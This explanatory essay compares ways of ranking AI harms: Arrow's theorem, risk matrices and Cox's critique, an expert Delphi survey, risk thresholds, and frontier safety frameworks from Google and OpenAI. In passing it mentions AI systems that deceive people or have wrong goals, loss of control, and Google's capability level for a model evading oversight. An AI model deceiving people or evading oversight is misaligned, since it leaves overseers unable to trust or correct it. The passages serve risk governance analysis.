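Majority voting shows the difficulty. Suppose three incidents, X, Y and Z, rank like this:

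| Kind of harm | Worst | Middle | Least bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | X | Y | Z |
| Financial loss | Y | Z | X |
| Privacy | Z | X | Y |

X is worse than Y on two of the three kinds (physical harm and privacy), Y is worse than Z on two (physical harm and financial loss), and Z is worse than X on two (financial loss and privacy). A rule that follows the majority of kinds therefore ranks them in a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) recounts Kenneth May's 1954 argument that people's own preferences are sometimes cyclic because they prefer whichever option is better by more criteria.

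Arrow's theorem covers every possible rule, not just majority voting. In terms of harms, its conditions are:

- The rule can handle any combination of rankings.
- It always produces a complete ranking, with no circles.
- If one incident is worse than another on every kind of harm, it is worse overall.
- The order of two incidents depends only on how those two compare on each kind of harm, and not on any other incident.
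- No single kind of harm always decides the order.

Each condition seems reasonable, but Arrow proved that no rule meets all five when there are at least three incidents to rank. In *Social Choice and Multicriterion Decision-Making*, he and Hervé Raynaud later studied the version with criteria, asking how a manager should rank many alternatives when the criteria conflict or can't be measured on a common scale. The committee's task is much the same.

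The philosopher Susan Hurley thought that the theorem doesn't carry over to moral criteria. She argued that a criterion, unlike a voter, can rank the same alternatives in only one way, so a rule doesn't need to handle every combination of rankings. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, reply that we may still not know in advance how the alternatives rank. This reply is especially strong for a severity scale, because a committee has to write its rule before the incidents happen.

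### Giving up one of the conditions

One way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to accept an incomplete ranking, in which one incident counts as worse than another only if it is at least as bad on every kind of harm and worse on at least one. These rankings would be hard to dispute, but there would be very few of them. A and B would be unranked relative to each other, as would any two of V, F, P and M if each caused only its own kind of harm.

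Another way to combine kinds of harm is to let the other incidents in a database affect the order of any two. For each kind of harm, a method named after Jean-Charles de Borda gives the worst of four incidents 4 points, the next 3, and so on, then adds up each incident's points. Suppose the order from worst to least severe is W, X, Y, Z for physical harm and X, W, Y, Z for both financial loss and privacy. X gets 3 + 4 + 4 = 11 points and W gets 4 + 3 + 3 = 10, so X is worst.

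Investigators then find more injuries in Y and Z, and the order for physical harm becomes W, Y, Z, X. X drops to 9 points while W keeps its 10, so W now ranks as worse than X, although nobody has learned anything new about either case. Such a change in a public database would be hard to explain to the victims of W or X.

A fixed priority order avoids the theorem by ranking cases on one kind of harm whenever they differ in it. Hedden and Nebel think such priorities are reasonable for some concepts but highly implausible for many others. For severity, the order would probably start with deaths. If officials used exact numbers instead of levels, one death would then outrank any amount of torture, fraud or surveillance that killed nobody.

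### Using more than the order

The theorem applies only to rules that use rankings alone. A severity scale gives more information than a ranking, because "severe" means more than "worse than the incident below". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that voters can avoid the theorem's result by grading candidates on a shared scale, such as good, acceptable and poor. With an odd number of voters, ranking candidates by median grade meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. Arrow acknowledged late in life that his framework had left out voting by grades.

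The median is a poor rule for harm. V is rated level 3 for physical harm and level 1 for everything else, so its median is level 1, "negligible". An attack that killed two million people and did no other kind of damage would also be rated negligible. The highest-level rule also meets the restated conditions and doesn't have this fault, which is probably the best theoretical argument for it.

However, grading avoids Arrow's theorem only if the grades mean the same thing to every voter. If voters have different thresholds for "good", their grades may carry no more information than their rankings, and a similar theorem applies. This is a problem for the MIT rubric because its levels may not match across columns. If they don't, the highest-level rule is no better justified than the others.

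Exact amounts don't remove the need to match different kinds of harm against each other. Amartya Sen showed that measuring the strength of each voter's preferences doesn't avoid Arrow's impossibility theorem unless those strengths can also be compared between voters. Similarly, knowing that an incident caused 2 deaths and a loss of 60 million dollars isn't enough to rank it without a rate for converting between deaths and dollars.

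Multiplying the amounts avoids having to set a price on a death, but it doesn't work for a severity scale because any incident missing one of the harms scores zero. If a score is deaths × dollars × records, counting in cents instead of dollars makes every score a hundred times larger and leaves the order unchanged. But B scores zero because it killed nobody, and so does a 5-billion-dollar fraud that caused no deaths.

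### Harms measured on different types of scale

Deaths and dollars can be measured on ratio scales, but damage to democracy can at best be ranked. Anna Khmelnitskaya proved a further theorem about combining different types of scale, and Hedden and Nebel take it as a serious threat to the idea of overall severity, and to overall comparisons of any other kind.

The theorem sorts the dimensions (here, kinds of harm) into groups. Within a group, all the dimensions have the same type of scale. Nobody can compare dimensions in different groups. Khmelnitskaya keeps conditions much like Arrow's and adds two more:

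- Small changes shouldn't have unlimited effects. A tiny change in one kind of harm shouldn't outweigh every possible change in the others.
- Rescaling shouldn't matter. Multiplying all the amounts on a ratio scale by the same number, or relabelling an ordinal scale in the same order, shouldn't change the ranking.

She proved that under these conditions one group of dimensions determines the whole ranking, and the other dimensions can't even break ties. If that group contained only deaths and financial losses, damage to democracy would never affect the ranking.

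Hedden and Nebel argue that the condition on rescaling is the mistake, because it treats a change of unit like a change in the amount of harm. Suppose one incident causes a death and another is a theft of 15 million dollars. If a death is counted as equal to a loss of 20 million dollars, the death is worse. Changing the unit to cents makes the theft 1.5 billion and the death 2 billion, so the death is still worse. But if the thief takes twice as much, the loss is 30 million dollars and the theft is worse.

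Both cases multiply a number by a constant, and the theorem requires the order to stay the same in both, although it should do so only in the first. Hedden and Nebel's solution is to work with quantities, such as 15 million dollars, instead of bare numbers, such as 15 million.

This answer seems right, and it removes the proof that merging unlike harms is impossible, but it doesn't show which way of merging them is correct. Hedden and Nebel describe one rule as an illustration, without claiming that it is attractive. The rule picks a reference amount for each dimension with a suitable scale, measures harms in multiples of those amounts, and adds up the results. For a dimension that has only an order, it just assigns numbers. A committee that copied the rule would have to choose, without guidance from the theorem, how many deaths match a given loss and how much worse voter suppression is than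 election interference.

### An attempt to use order alone

*AI Harmonics* tries to rank harms without any assumption about the size of the steps. It compares whole categories of harm, such as political or physical, by looking at whom they affect. The method has three steps:

1. Put nine groups of people in order of how severe it is when a harm reaches them. The example order starts with artists and content creators and ends with the general public. Users of the method can choose another order.
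2. For each category of harm, work out what share of the recorded cases affected each group. The shares come from 816 annotations of AI incidents.
3. Draw a curve with the running total of these shares along the bottom and each group's rank, divided by nine, up the side. The category's score is the area under the curve.

Political and economic harm scored highest, at 0.85, followed by physical and psychological harm, at 0.73 each. Financial and business harm scored lowest, at 0.51.

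*AI Harmonics* stresses that the numbers attached to the groups don't matter, so giving the general public a 10 instead of a 9 would change nothing. That is true, but only because the formula discards those numbers and uses 1/9, 2/9, 3/9 and so on in their place. These are equal steps. The area under the curve works out as:

score = (average rank − 0.5) ÷ 9

An average of ranks depends on how far apart the ranks are. Suppose half the cases in one category affect the lowest group and half affect the highest. The average rank is 5 and the score is 0.50. In a second category, every case affects the sixth group, so its score is 0.61 and it ranks higher. If harm to the highest group counts as 20 instead of 9, the order of the groups stays the same, but the averages become 10.5 and 6 and the first category ranks higher. The method therefore fails the test of using only the order of the groups.

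*AI Harmonics* also presents the score as a measure of how concentrated the harm is. But a category in which every case affects the fifth group scores 0.50, the same as the category split between the top and bottom groups, even though the harm is distributed very differently.

The method's robustness checks test the order of the groups but not the spacing. One check swapped neighbouring groups up to five times, and the ranking of the categories hardly changed, with correlations of at least 0.97. Another tried every possible order of the groups, and the score for political and economic harm ranged from 0.13 to 0.86. Small disagreements about the order therefore have little effect on the result, but large ones can reverse it.

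The curves themselves depend only on the order of the groups. If one category's curve is higher than another's along its whole length, that category ranks higher, however far apart the groups are. If the curves cross, the order of the groups isn't enough to rank the two categories. A version of the method that compared curves instead of areas would use order alone, as intended, but would leave some pairs unranked. It would still measure who was harmed and not how badly, so a bruise and a death among the users of a product would count the same.

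### How governments merge unlike harms

Governments have long combined different kinds of harm to plan for emergencies. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of its assessment of the most serious risks to the country. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, officials imagine a reasonable worst case for each risk and score each dimension of harm, such as fatalities, casualties and economic cost, from 0 to 5 by its scope, scale and duration. They then combine these into a single impact score.

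The list increasingly covers the kinds of harm that AI can cause. Defence Online (2026) reports that the 2026 edition added seven risks, including several cyber threats and interference in the democratic process. Officials therefore have to place something like M on the same list as power cuts and pandemics. They have treated AI itself differently. When an MP asked in February 2026 whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI, a minister replied that the 2025 edition had referred to AI as a chronic risk, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

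Two of the new cyber entries have the same impact score, although they describe different kinds of harm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a cyber attack on the water system that could cause deaths and physical and mental illness, with recovery taking several months. An attack on policing systems could compromise investigations and prosecutions, endanger staff and damage the police's reputation. It might also put lives at risk by weakening frontline policing, but its most severe effects would probably last several days. The two attacks may be about equally bad, but a reader can't check that from a single merged score.

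A change in one kind of harm can also change the whole score. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that officials raised the impact score for water infrastructure failure to 5, or catastrophic, after finding that it would affect essential services much more than they had expected. ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security compared to that of chemical weapons* reports that the 2023 register gave cyber attacks on infrastructure an impact score of 3, higher than small chemical attacks like the Salisbury poisoning. That order is reasonable if disruption to millions of people can outweigh a few deaths, but someone who always ranks deaths above disruption might reject it.

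The Dutch national risk assessment uses a weighted sum. Analysts rate each scenario from A (limited) to E (catastrophic) on criteria such as deaths, costs, disruption of daily life and damage to democratic institutions. They then convert the letters into numbers that rise by a constant factor, which makes the choice of *k* explicit. With equal weights, the factor can change which of the two incidents at the start of this section ranks higher. The hospital attack scores 12 and the fraud 10 with a factor of 2, but the attack scores 27 and the fraud 29 with a factor of 3.

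Switzerland converts each kind of damage into francs and adds up the results. The earlier calculation used the same method to equate the hospital attack with a loss of 140.5 million dollars. The method avoids the trouble with labels and wide levels, because officials work with amounts from the start, and anyone who disagrees with the price of a death can change it and recalculate the total. But it needs a price for every kind of harm. For an incident like M, officials would have to price damage to an election, and neither surveys of victims nor criminal sentences provide a reliable figure.

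## Combining severity with likelihood

Severity levels leave out likelihood. That is fine for an incident that has already happened, but someone choosing which future harms to prevent also needs to know how likely each one is. Many organisations combine the two in a risk matrix, a grid that assigns a risk level to each combination of severity and likelihood.

### Building a matrix and reading it

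The matrix below uses the MIT rubric's severity levels for physical harm and invented bands for the chance that the harm happens within a year. Each cell's score is the severity level multiplied by the likelihood level. Scores up to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 12 as medium, and 15 or more as high.

| Likelihood | 1: minor injuries at most | 2: worse injuries, no deaths | 3: 1 to 99 deaths | 4: 100 to 1 million deaths | 5: over 1 million deaths |
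|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: over 10% | 5 medium | 10 medium | 15 high | 20 high | 25 high |
| 4: 1% to 10% | 4 low | 8 medium | 12 medium | 16 high | 20 high |
| 3: 0.1% to 1% | 3 low | 6 medium | 9 medium | 12 medium | 15 high |
| 2: 0.01% to 0.1% | 2 low | 4 low | 6 medium | 8 medium | 10 medium |
| 1: under 0.01% | 1 low | 2 low | 3 low | 4 low | 5 medium |

A fault in dosing software that has a 2 per cent chance of killing 30 patients belongs in the level 3 column and the 1 to 10 per cent row. It scores 12, a medium risk. Organisations usually attach an instruction to each risk rating. In the oil and gas industry, according to JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), low risks are acceptable, medium risks need to be monitored and, if possible, reduced, and high risks must be reduced.

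Risk X is a 9 per cent chance of 90 deaths, and risk Y is a 1.1 per cent chance of 110 deaths. Multiplying each probability by the number of deaths gives the expected deaths, the average if the same situation happened many times. X has 8.1 expected deaths and Y has about 1.2, so X is almost seven times as large by this measure.

The matrix ranks them the other way round. Both likelihoods fall in the 1 to 10 per cent band, but Y's 110 deaths are just enough for severity level 4, while X's 90 deaths put it at level 3. Y therefore scores 16, which is high, and X scores 12, which is medium. An organisation that dealt with high risks first would start with Y.

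### What Cox showed about risk matrices

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that matrices are prone to such reversals. They also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, a problem called range compression. The cell that contains Y, for example, covers risks from a 1 per cent chance of 100 deaths (1 expected death) to a 10 per cent chance of a million (100,000 expected deaths). Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10 per cent.

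Risk matrices perform worst when the more severe harms are less likely. For example, a two-by-two matrix might divide losses at 50 million dollars and likelihoods at 50 per cent. A risk is low if it is below both boundaries, medium if above one, and high if above both.

| Risk | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 40% chance of losing $40 million | $16 million | Low |
| 70% chance of losing $10 million | $7 million | Medium |
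| 10% chance of losing $70 million | $7 million | Medium |

When a risk matrix gives the largest risk the lowest rating, an organisation would do better on average by deciding at random. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. This matters for AI because chatbots make small mistakes every day, while disasters are rare.

Cox also worked out what a coherent matrix would need. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the three conditions:

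- Weak consistency: every risk in the highest category is larger than every risk in the lowest.
- Betweenness: a small rise in both severity and likelihood can't move a risk from the lowest category straight to the highest.
- Consistent colouring: as far as possible, risks of equal size get the same rating. No grid can achieve this fully, so Cox requires it only for the highest and lowest categories.

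The shape of the cells makes full consistency impossible. On a chart of severity against likelihood, points with the same expected harm form a curve, since a larger harm needs a smaller probability to give the same product. The cells have horizontal and vertical boundaries, so the curve cuts across them. Some points in a higher-rated cell can therefore be below the curve while points in a neighbouring lower-rated cell are above it.

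In a weakly consistent matrix, a high cell cannot share an edge with a low one, and no high cell can be in the bottom row or the left-hand column. The matrix therefore needs at least three categories.

The five-by-five matrix above has three categories and no high ratings in the forbidden cells, but it still fails weak consistency. It rates a 0.009 per cent chance of 900,000 deaths (81 expected deaths) as low and an 11 per cent chance of one death (0.11 expected deaths) as high. Changing the cell with severity 4 and likelihood 1 from low to medium would fix this, at least for deaths, but X and Y would still be in the wrong order.

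In a matrix that meets all three conditions, every cell in the bottom row and left-hand column must be low, and the next row and column can't contain any high cells. If the matrix has equal steps, this leaves only one way to colour a three-by-three or four-by-four grid with three categories. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, notes that a five-by-five grid can be coloured in two ways.

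Even a matrix that meets the conditions can rank risks wrongly. Suppose a three-by-three matrix divides likelihood and severity into equal thirds, with severity running from 0 to 100. A 30 per cent chance of a harm of size 95 falls in the bottom row, so it is rated low. A 35 per cent chance of a harm of size 35 falls in the middle cell, so it is rated medium, although its expected harm is less than half as large (12.25 against 28.5).

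Equal steps are also a poor choice for rare disasters. In a five-by-five matrix with equal steps, the bottom row covers every likelihood up to 20 per cent, so a 19 per cent chance of the worst harm on the scale would be rated low.

### Multiplying levels and moving boundaries

The score in each cell is the product of two ordinal numbers, so it depends on how the designer numbered the levels. JPT summarises a study by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel of 30 papers that recommended and used matrices in the oil and gas industry. Twenty-five papers gave worse or likelier outcomes higher numbers, and five gave them lower numbers. Both conventions seem reasonable, but they can produce opposite rankings.

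For example, a moderate risk might have severity 3 and likelihood 3, and a catastrophe severity 5 and likelihood 1. If higher numbers are worse, multiplying them gives the moderate risk a score of 9 and the catastrophe a score of 5, so the moderate risk ranks first. If both scales are reversed so that 1 is worst, the catastrophe has severity 1 and likelihood 5, while the moderate risk keeps its 3 and 3. The scores are still 9 and 5, but the lower score is now worse, so the catastrophe ranks first. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports that Bratvold gave a similar example from drilling, in which reversing the scoring changed the order of "severe losses" and preventing a blowout.

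The study also found that small changes to the boundaries between categories could reorder the risks. If the boundary between severity levels 3 and 4 were 80 deaths instead of 100, X and Y would both be level 4 and tie. Scores can also distort the size of a difference. Moving from the fourth likelihood band to the fifth raises a score by a quarter, although the typical likelihood in the fifth band may be about ten times as high.

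Adding the levels would work better than multiplying them if every step on both scales were tenfold. Multiplying two quantities is equivalent to adding their logarithms, and levels with tenfold steps are rough logarithms. If every level also had an upper and a lower limit, two risks would be in the right order whenever their totals differed by at least 2, but might not be if they differed by 1. Krisper describes a car safety standard that adds levels on scales of roughly this kind. But the MIT rubric's levels for deaths vary too much in width for a difference of 2 to guarantee the right order.

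The ranking also depends on how analysts group events. Krisper repeats an example from Cox and colleagues in which one machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both could get the highest frequency rating, but the second leak would rank higher because each spill is larger, even though the first machine leaks 52.5 pounds a week. Analysts could similarly underrate an AI system that does a small amount of harm thousands of times a day, unless they treat a week or a year of that harm as one event.

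### The case for using a matrix anyway

People who use matrices mostly defend them as aids to discussion. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, writes that a matrix can promote robust discussion, which is "sometimes more useful than the actual rating". Someone who has to put a fraud and a chemical attack on the same grid must at least explain why one seems more likely. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* says that a matrix helps senior managers see the most significant risks without overloading them with detail about lesser ones.

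These are real advantages, but a list of estimated probabilities and harms would also prompt discussion, and sorting it by expected harm would put X above Y. Thomas and colleagues found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions. The main benefit claimed for matrices is therefore untested, though this isn't evidence that they make decisions worse.

Better design helps to some extent. Cox's results suggest that careful design can prevent only the worst reversals, so the process-safety consultancy Primatech seems too optimistic in saying that designers can avoid reversals by mapping levels carefully onto risk rankings. The Winton Centre's *Which risk should I fix?* describes a matrix whose cells get larger as the risk increases, like the one in the UK's 2020 National Risk Register. In a study, people using this matrix correctly answered only 11 of 18 questions comparing risks.

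A matrix is probably good enough for picking out which risks on a long list need a closer look. It is a bad way to choose between two risks near the top of the list, or to divide a budget. For a budget, officials also need to know how much each measure would reduce the risk and what it would cost.

### Averaging over severity levels

An event can have several possible outcomes. A cyberattack on a hospital might do nothing, close a ward or kill hundreds of people, so an analyst who has to choose one cell must decide which outcome to rate. Alternatively, the analyst can estimate a probability for each severity level. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives an example in which levels 1 to 5 have probabilities of 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5 per cent. Multiplying each level by its probability and adding the results gives an "expected severity" of 2.55.

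Averages of this kind hide how bad the worst outcomes are. A harm that is certain to be level 3 and a harm with an even chance of being level 1 or level 5 both have an average of 3. On the MIT rubric for deaths, the first kills at most 99 people, while the second has a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a million.

MIT FutureTech plots this average against the probability that the harm is level 3 or above, and says that harms in the upper right of the chart need immediate attention. The certain level 3 harm and the gamble both average 3, but the probability is 100 per cent for the certain harm and 50 per cent for the gamble. The certain harm therefore looks more urgent, even though it would cause at most 99 deaths. For anyone worried about disasters, the probability of reaching level 5 would be a better second number.

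### What 272 experts estimated

The chart's data come from a Delphi survey by Saeri and colleagues, published in June 2026. In a Delphi survey, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what others said. The researchers invited experts, asked them to nominate colleagues, and let people volunteer. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. The 272 who qualified came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

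For each of the 24 risks, experts spread 100 points over the severity levels twice, using the highest level if several kinds of harm were possible. They first assumed five years in which organisations and governments continued their existing practices, then five years with "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. Between rounds, they saw charts of everyone's answers and the reasons people gave.

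Because experts rated only the risks they knew about, the number of experts ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems that nobody can interpret. These were the five risks with the highest averages if existing practices continued:

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 120 |
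| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 68 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 84 |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 80 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 71 |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from abilities such as designing weapons or deceiving people, whether through misuse, an accident or an AI system with the wrong goals. Its average ties with that of competitive dynamics, but the experts gave it a chance of catastrophe almost 5 percentage points higher. A government that mainly wanted to prevent catastrophes would therefore put dangerous capabilities first. The intervals overlap, though, so the difference in the chance of catastrophe is uncertain.

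Experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more for 18 of the 24 risks. When they assumed pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks, their average severity ratings fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points. Their estimates of the chance of catastrophe fell to 12 per cent for dangerous capabilities and 7 per cent for competitive dynamics. Five risks stayed above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization. None of the 24 fell below 5 per cent.

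In a separate question, all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 per cent), followed by power centralization (23.5 per cent). Overreliance on AI and unsafe use came eighth, but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may have come to mind more easily, or that experts cared about things the rubric doesn't capture. The second explanation is plausible, because the rubric has no column for emotional dependence or loss of autonomy. But the comparison can't show which explanation is right, because all the experts chose their top concerns, while only the 111 who claimed knowledge of overreliance rated its severity.

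### Which findings survive the caveats

The researchers warn that the experts were specialists in AI risk with no record of accurate forecasting, and that such specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues, and each expert may have rated the areas that worried them most. Of those who gave a region, 79 per cent were in Europe or North America. The percentages therefore summarise what these experts believed and are not measured frequencies.

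Another problem is that "catastrophe" includes both a million deaths and a loss of 100 billion dollars, and experts may have pictured different ones. One expert who rated discrimination by AI systems discussed whether its costs would stay below 20 billion dollars a year, which adds up to 100 billion over five years. That is only about 0.02 per cent of the world's economic output over the same period. A 10 per cent chance of that loss is much less alarming than a 10 per cent chance of a million deaths.

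The probabilities of the 18 risks also can't simply be combined, because one event, such as a cyberattack by a state with too much power, could belong to several risks at once. If the risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85 per cent. The researchers did not estimate the combined chance and warn against treating the result as such an estimate.

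Given these caveats, the order of the top five is unreliable. Their averages differ by at most 0.05, different groups of experts rated them, and changing the label on the top level can reorder them. The finding that mitigations would help is more reliable because it compares answers from the same expert. However, it is unsurprising, and experts may have had very different policies in mind because the researchers described the mitigations in only one sentence.

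Saeri and colleagues argue that many systems of risk regulation would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. They say their estimates agree with those of forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. Their conclusion is robust for catastrophes that kill a million people, because even a 1 per cent chance would mean 10,000 expected deaths. It is much weaker for losses of 100 billion dollars spread over five years.

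In the survey's other main finding, experts judged users and the public to be the most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers of general-purpose AI and governments to be the most responsible for reducing them. This finding doesn't depend on the severity levels.

### When nobody can estimate the likelihood

Experts in the survey disagreed most about the chance of the worst outcomes, especially for risks with no past cases. For some AI risks, a single figure such as 2 per cent would give a false impression of knowledge.

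An honest estimate might range from 0.001 to 5 per cent, which covers four of the five likelihood bands in the five-by-five matrix. A level 5 harm could then score anywhere from 5 to 20, or from medium to high. *On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams* (2016) reviews ways of showing uncertainty on such a diagram. For example, an analyst could draw a line through every cell the risk might belong in, instead of a point in one cell.

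Multiplying severity by likelihood doesn't work for some harms. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity would appear to be infinite. Infinity times any probability above zero is still infinity, so a one-in-a-billion chance would be exactly as bad as a one-in-ten chance. That can't be right, since everyone would prefer the first. A committee could instead give extinction a very large but finite value, but that value would largely determine the ranking.

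Sometimes a decision doesn't require a precise probability. Suppose a safeguard costs 40 million dollars and would prevent an accident that would kill 2,000 people. At 20 million dollars a death, the accident is as bad as a loss of 40 billion dollars, so the safeguard is worth its cost if the accident has more than a 0.1 per cent chance of happening. Analysts who disagree about whether the chance is 1 or 5 per cent can still agree to pay for it.

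If their estimates range from 0.001 to 5 per cent, this test is inconclusive. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes robust decision making, a method used for climate risks. Planners test each option against many possible futures and look for one that does acceptably well in most of them. Ziosi and colleagues note that such methods remain largely untested for advanced AI. The method also still requires comparing harms, because someone has to decide which outcomes are acceptable.

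### Setting a limit on risk

A regulator can set a limit on how much risk it will accept instead of ranking risks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls this limit a risk threshold and defines it by both the likelihood and the severity of harm. Under US aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For nuclear plants in the UK, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those two levels, operators must usually keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing so is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

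A regulator can also set limits on how often harms of different sizes may occur and draw them as a line on a chart. One axis shows the number of deaths, and the other shows the yearly frequency of events that kill at least that many people. This avoids the matrix's wide cells because analysts plot numbers instead of levels.

Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in setting risk thresholds for AI. Companies would have to consider harm to society directly, and would find it harder to decide after the fact that whatever risk they took was acceptable. Using the same units for different dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, would also help companies spend consistently on safety.

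The main drawback of risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably. A company that wants to release a model also has an incentive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that require stronger safeguards. Companies would then base most decisions on the capability thresholds. In their view, risk estimates could inform a decision directly but shouldn't determine it.

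Suppose a regulator decides that a model may raise the yearly chance of a deadly biological attack by at most 1 in 1,000, and analysts expect ten groups to attempt an attack each year. The model may then raise each attempt's chance of success by about 1 in 10,000, and testers look for the level of biological skill at which it would do so. If 100 groups made attempts, the allowed increase per attempt would be only 1 in 100,000. The skill threshold is easier to test than the risk, but it is no more reliable than the estimated number of attempts.

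That seems a sensible compromise, as long as companies publish the estimate so that others can correct it. It still leaves the problem of comparing unlike harms. A regulator can set separate limits for deaths and stolen money without deciding how much stolen money is as bad as one death, but it has to decide that to tell whether the two limits are equally strict.

Companies have mostly adopted the second half of the proposal without the first. Ziosi and colleagues report that AI developers usually define acceptable risk by what a model can do, and seldom by the likelihood and severity of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework 0 per cent on whether it expressed its risk tolerance fully in numbers, because the framework gave no probability for any specific risk. Researchers have since proposed numerical risk tiers and more detailed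 models of how harm could happen. Ziosi and colleagues add that capability thresholds are a poor fit for risks such as violations of fundamental rights, which performance tests may not reveal.

Many developers instead estimate marginal risk, which is how much risk a model adds compared with some baseline, such as the company's previous model or a competitor's. Marginal risk is often easier to estimate than total risk, but if each model is compared with the one before it, small increases can add up. Suppose each new model is allowed to add up to 0.25 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster. If the chance starts at 1 per cent, ten models can each pass the test while the chance rises to 3.5 per cent. A limit on total risk would catch the increase, but to set one, developers would have to estimate total risk, which they were trying to avoid.

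## Tying levels to safeguards and legal duties

AI companies set capability thresholds for their most advanced ("frontier") models. These thresholds are levels of ability rather than harm. To set one, a company works out what abilities a model would need to contribute to a disaster. If tests show that a model has those abilities, the company is supposed to protect the model better, restrict its use or stop developing it.

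Companies set these levels separately for each domain, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, but often give them the same names. OpenAI, for example, uses "High" and "Critical" for both biology and cybersecurity. A reader may assume that a Critical rating is equally alarming in both.

### What would make two levels equal

Suppose a model that just reaches a company's level for biology would add a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people. That is 10 expected deaths a year. Suppose a model that just reaches the same-named level for cyberattacks would add $2 billion a year in expected losses. If a death is valued at $20 million, those losses are as bad as 100 deaths, so the cyber level would represent ten times as much expected harm as the biology level.

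These figures are invented, and the frameworks of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic contain no comparable real figures. OpenAI writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But the levels it publishes describe only what a model can do, so outsiders can't check whether the levels match those estimates.

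Levels with the same name might still be equal in a weaker sense if they call for equally strong safeguards. This is easier to check because the companies publish at least some of the safeguards.

### One security level for three reasons

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which reached version 3.1 in April, has two kinds of level. At a "critical capability level", a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A "tracked capability level", new in this version, covers harm that is significant but not severe. Google does not define "significant" or "severe" by a number of deaths or dollars.

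Three of the critical levels concern misuse. A model reaches one of them if its help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or manipulation could cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". For all three, Google recommends "Security level 2+" protection against theft of the model. Level 2 comes from a scale by the research organisation RAND, and the plus stands for extra measures against dishonest employees and well-resourced non-state groups.

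Google explains separately why each level doesn't need stronger security:

| Ability | Why Google doesn't recommend more security |
|---|---|
| Weapons | The people whom the model would help most are unlikely to be capable of stealing it |
| Cyberattacks | Automated defences and changes in people's behaviour could limit the damage, and more security would slow innovation |
| Manipulation | The harm would develop more slowly, and society could defend itself |

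The shared security level reflects a balance of harm, the risk of theft, society's defences and cost. None of the reasons for it is that the three harms are equally bad, and Google thinks a leaked weapons model could be especially damaging because some defences are so hard to build. A severe case of manipulation could be much more or much less harmful than a severe cyberattack and still get the same level.

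Google recommends security level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 for one that could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI. Neither ability hurts anyone directly, but Google is concerned that a thief with such a model could quickly build others with all the dangerous abilities. That is a good reason for stronger security, but the levels don't work as a severity scale, because they would rank automated research as worse than a biological attack.

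The tracked levels don't cover every domain either. Google has one for weapons and one for a model's ability to evade oversight, but none for cyberattacks or manipulation. The framework therefore has a level for a model that could cause significant but not severe harm through a chemical weapon, but not for one that could cause the same degree of harm through hacking.

For safeguards other than security, Google decides case by case whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It may consider marginal risk, which is lower if another company already offers a model with the same ability and weaker protections. The safeguards required at a given level could therefore weaken after a competitor's release, even though the harm would be just as severe.

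### OpenAI's High and Critical ratings

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines a High capability as one that significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. A Critical capability creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of route to such harm. The Critical level therefore depends on how new the danger is and doesn't require more deaths or larger losses than High.

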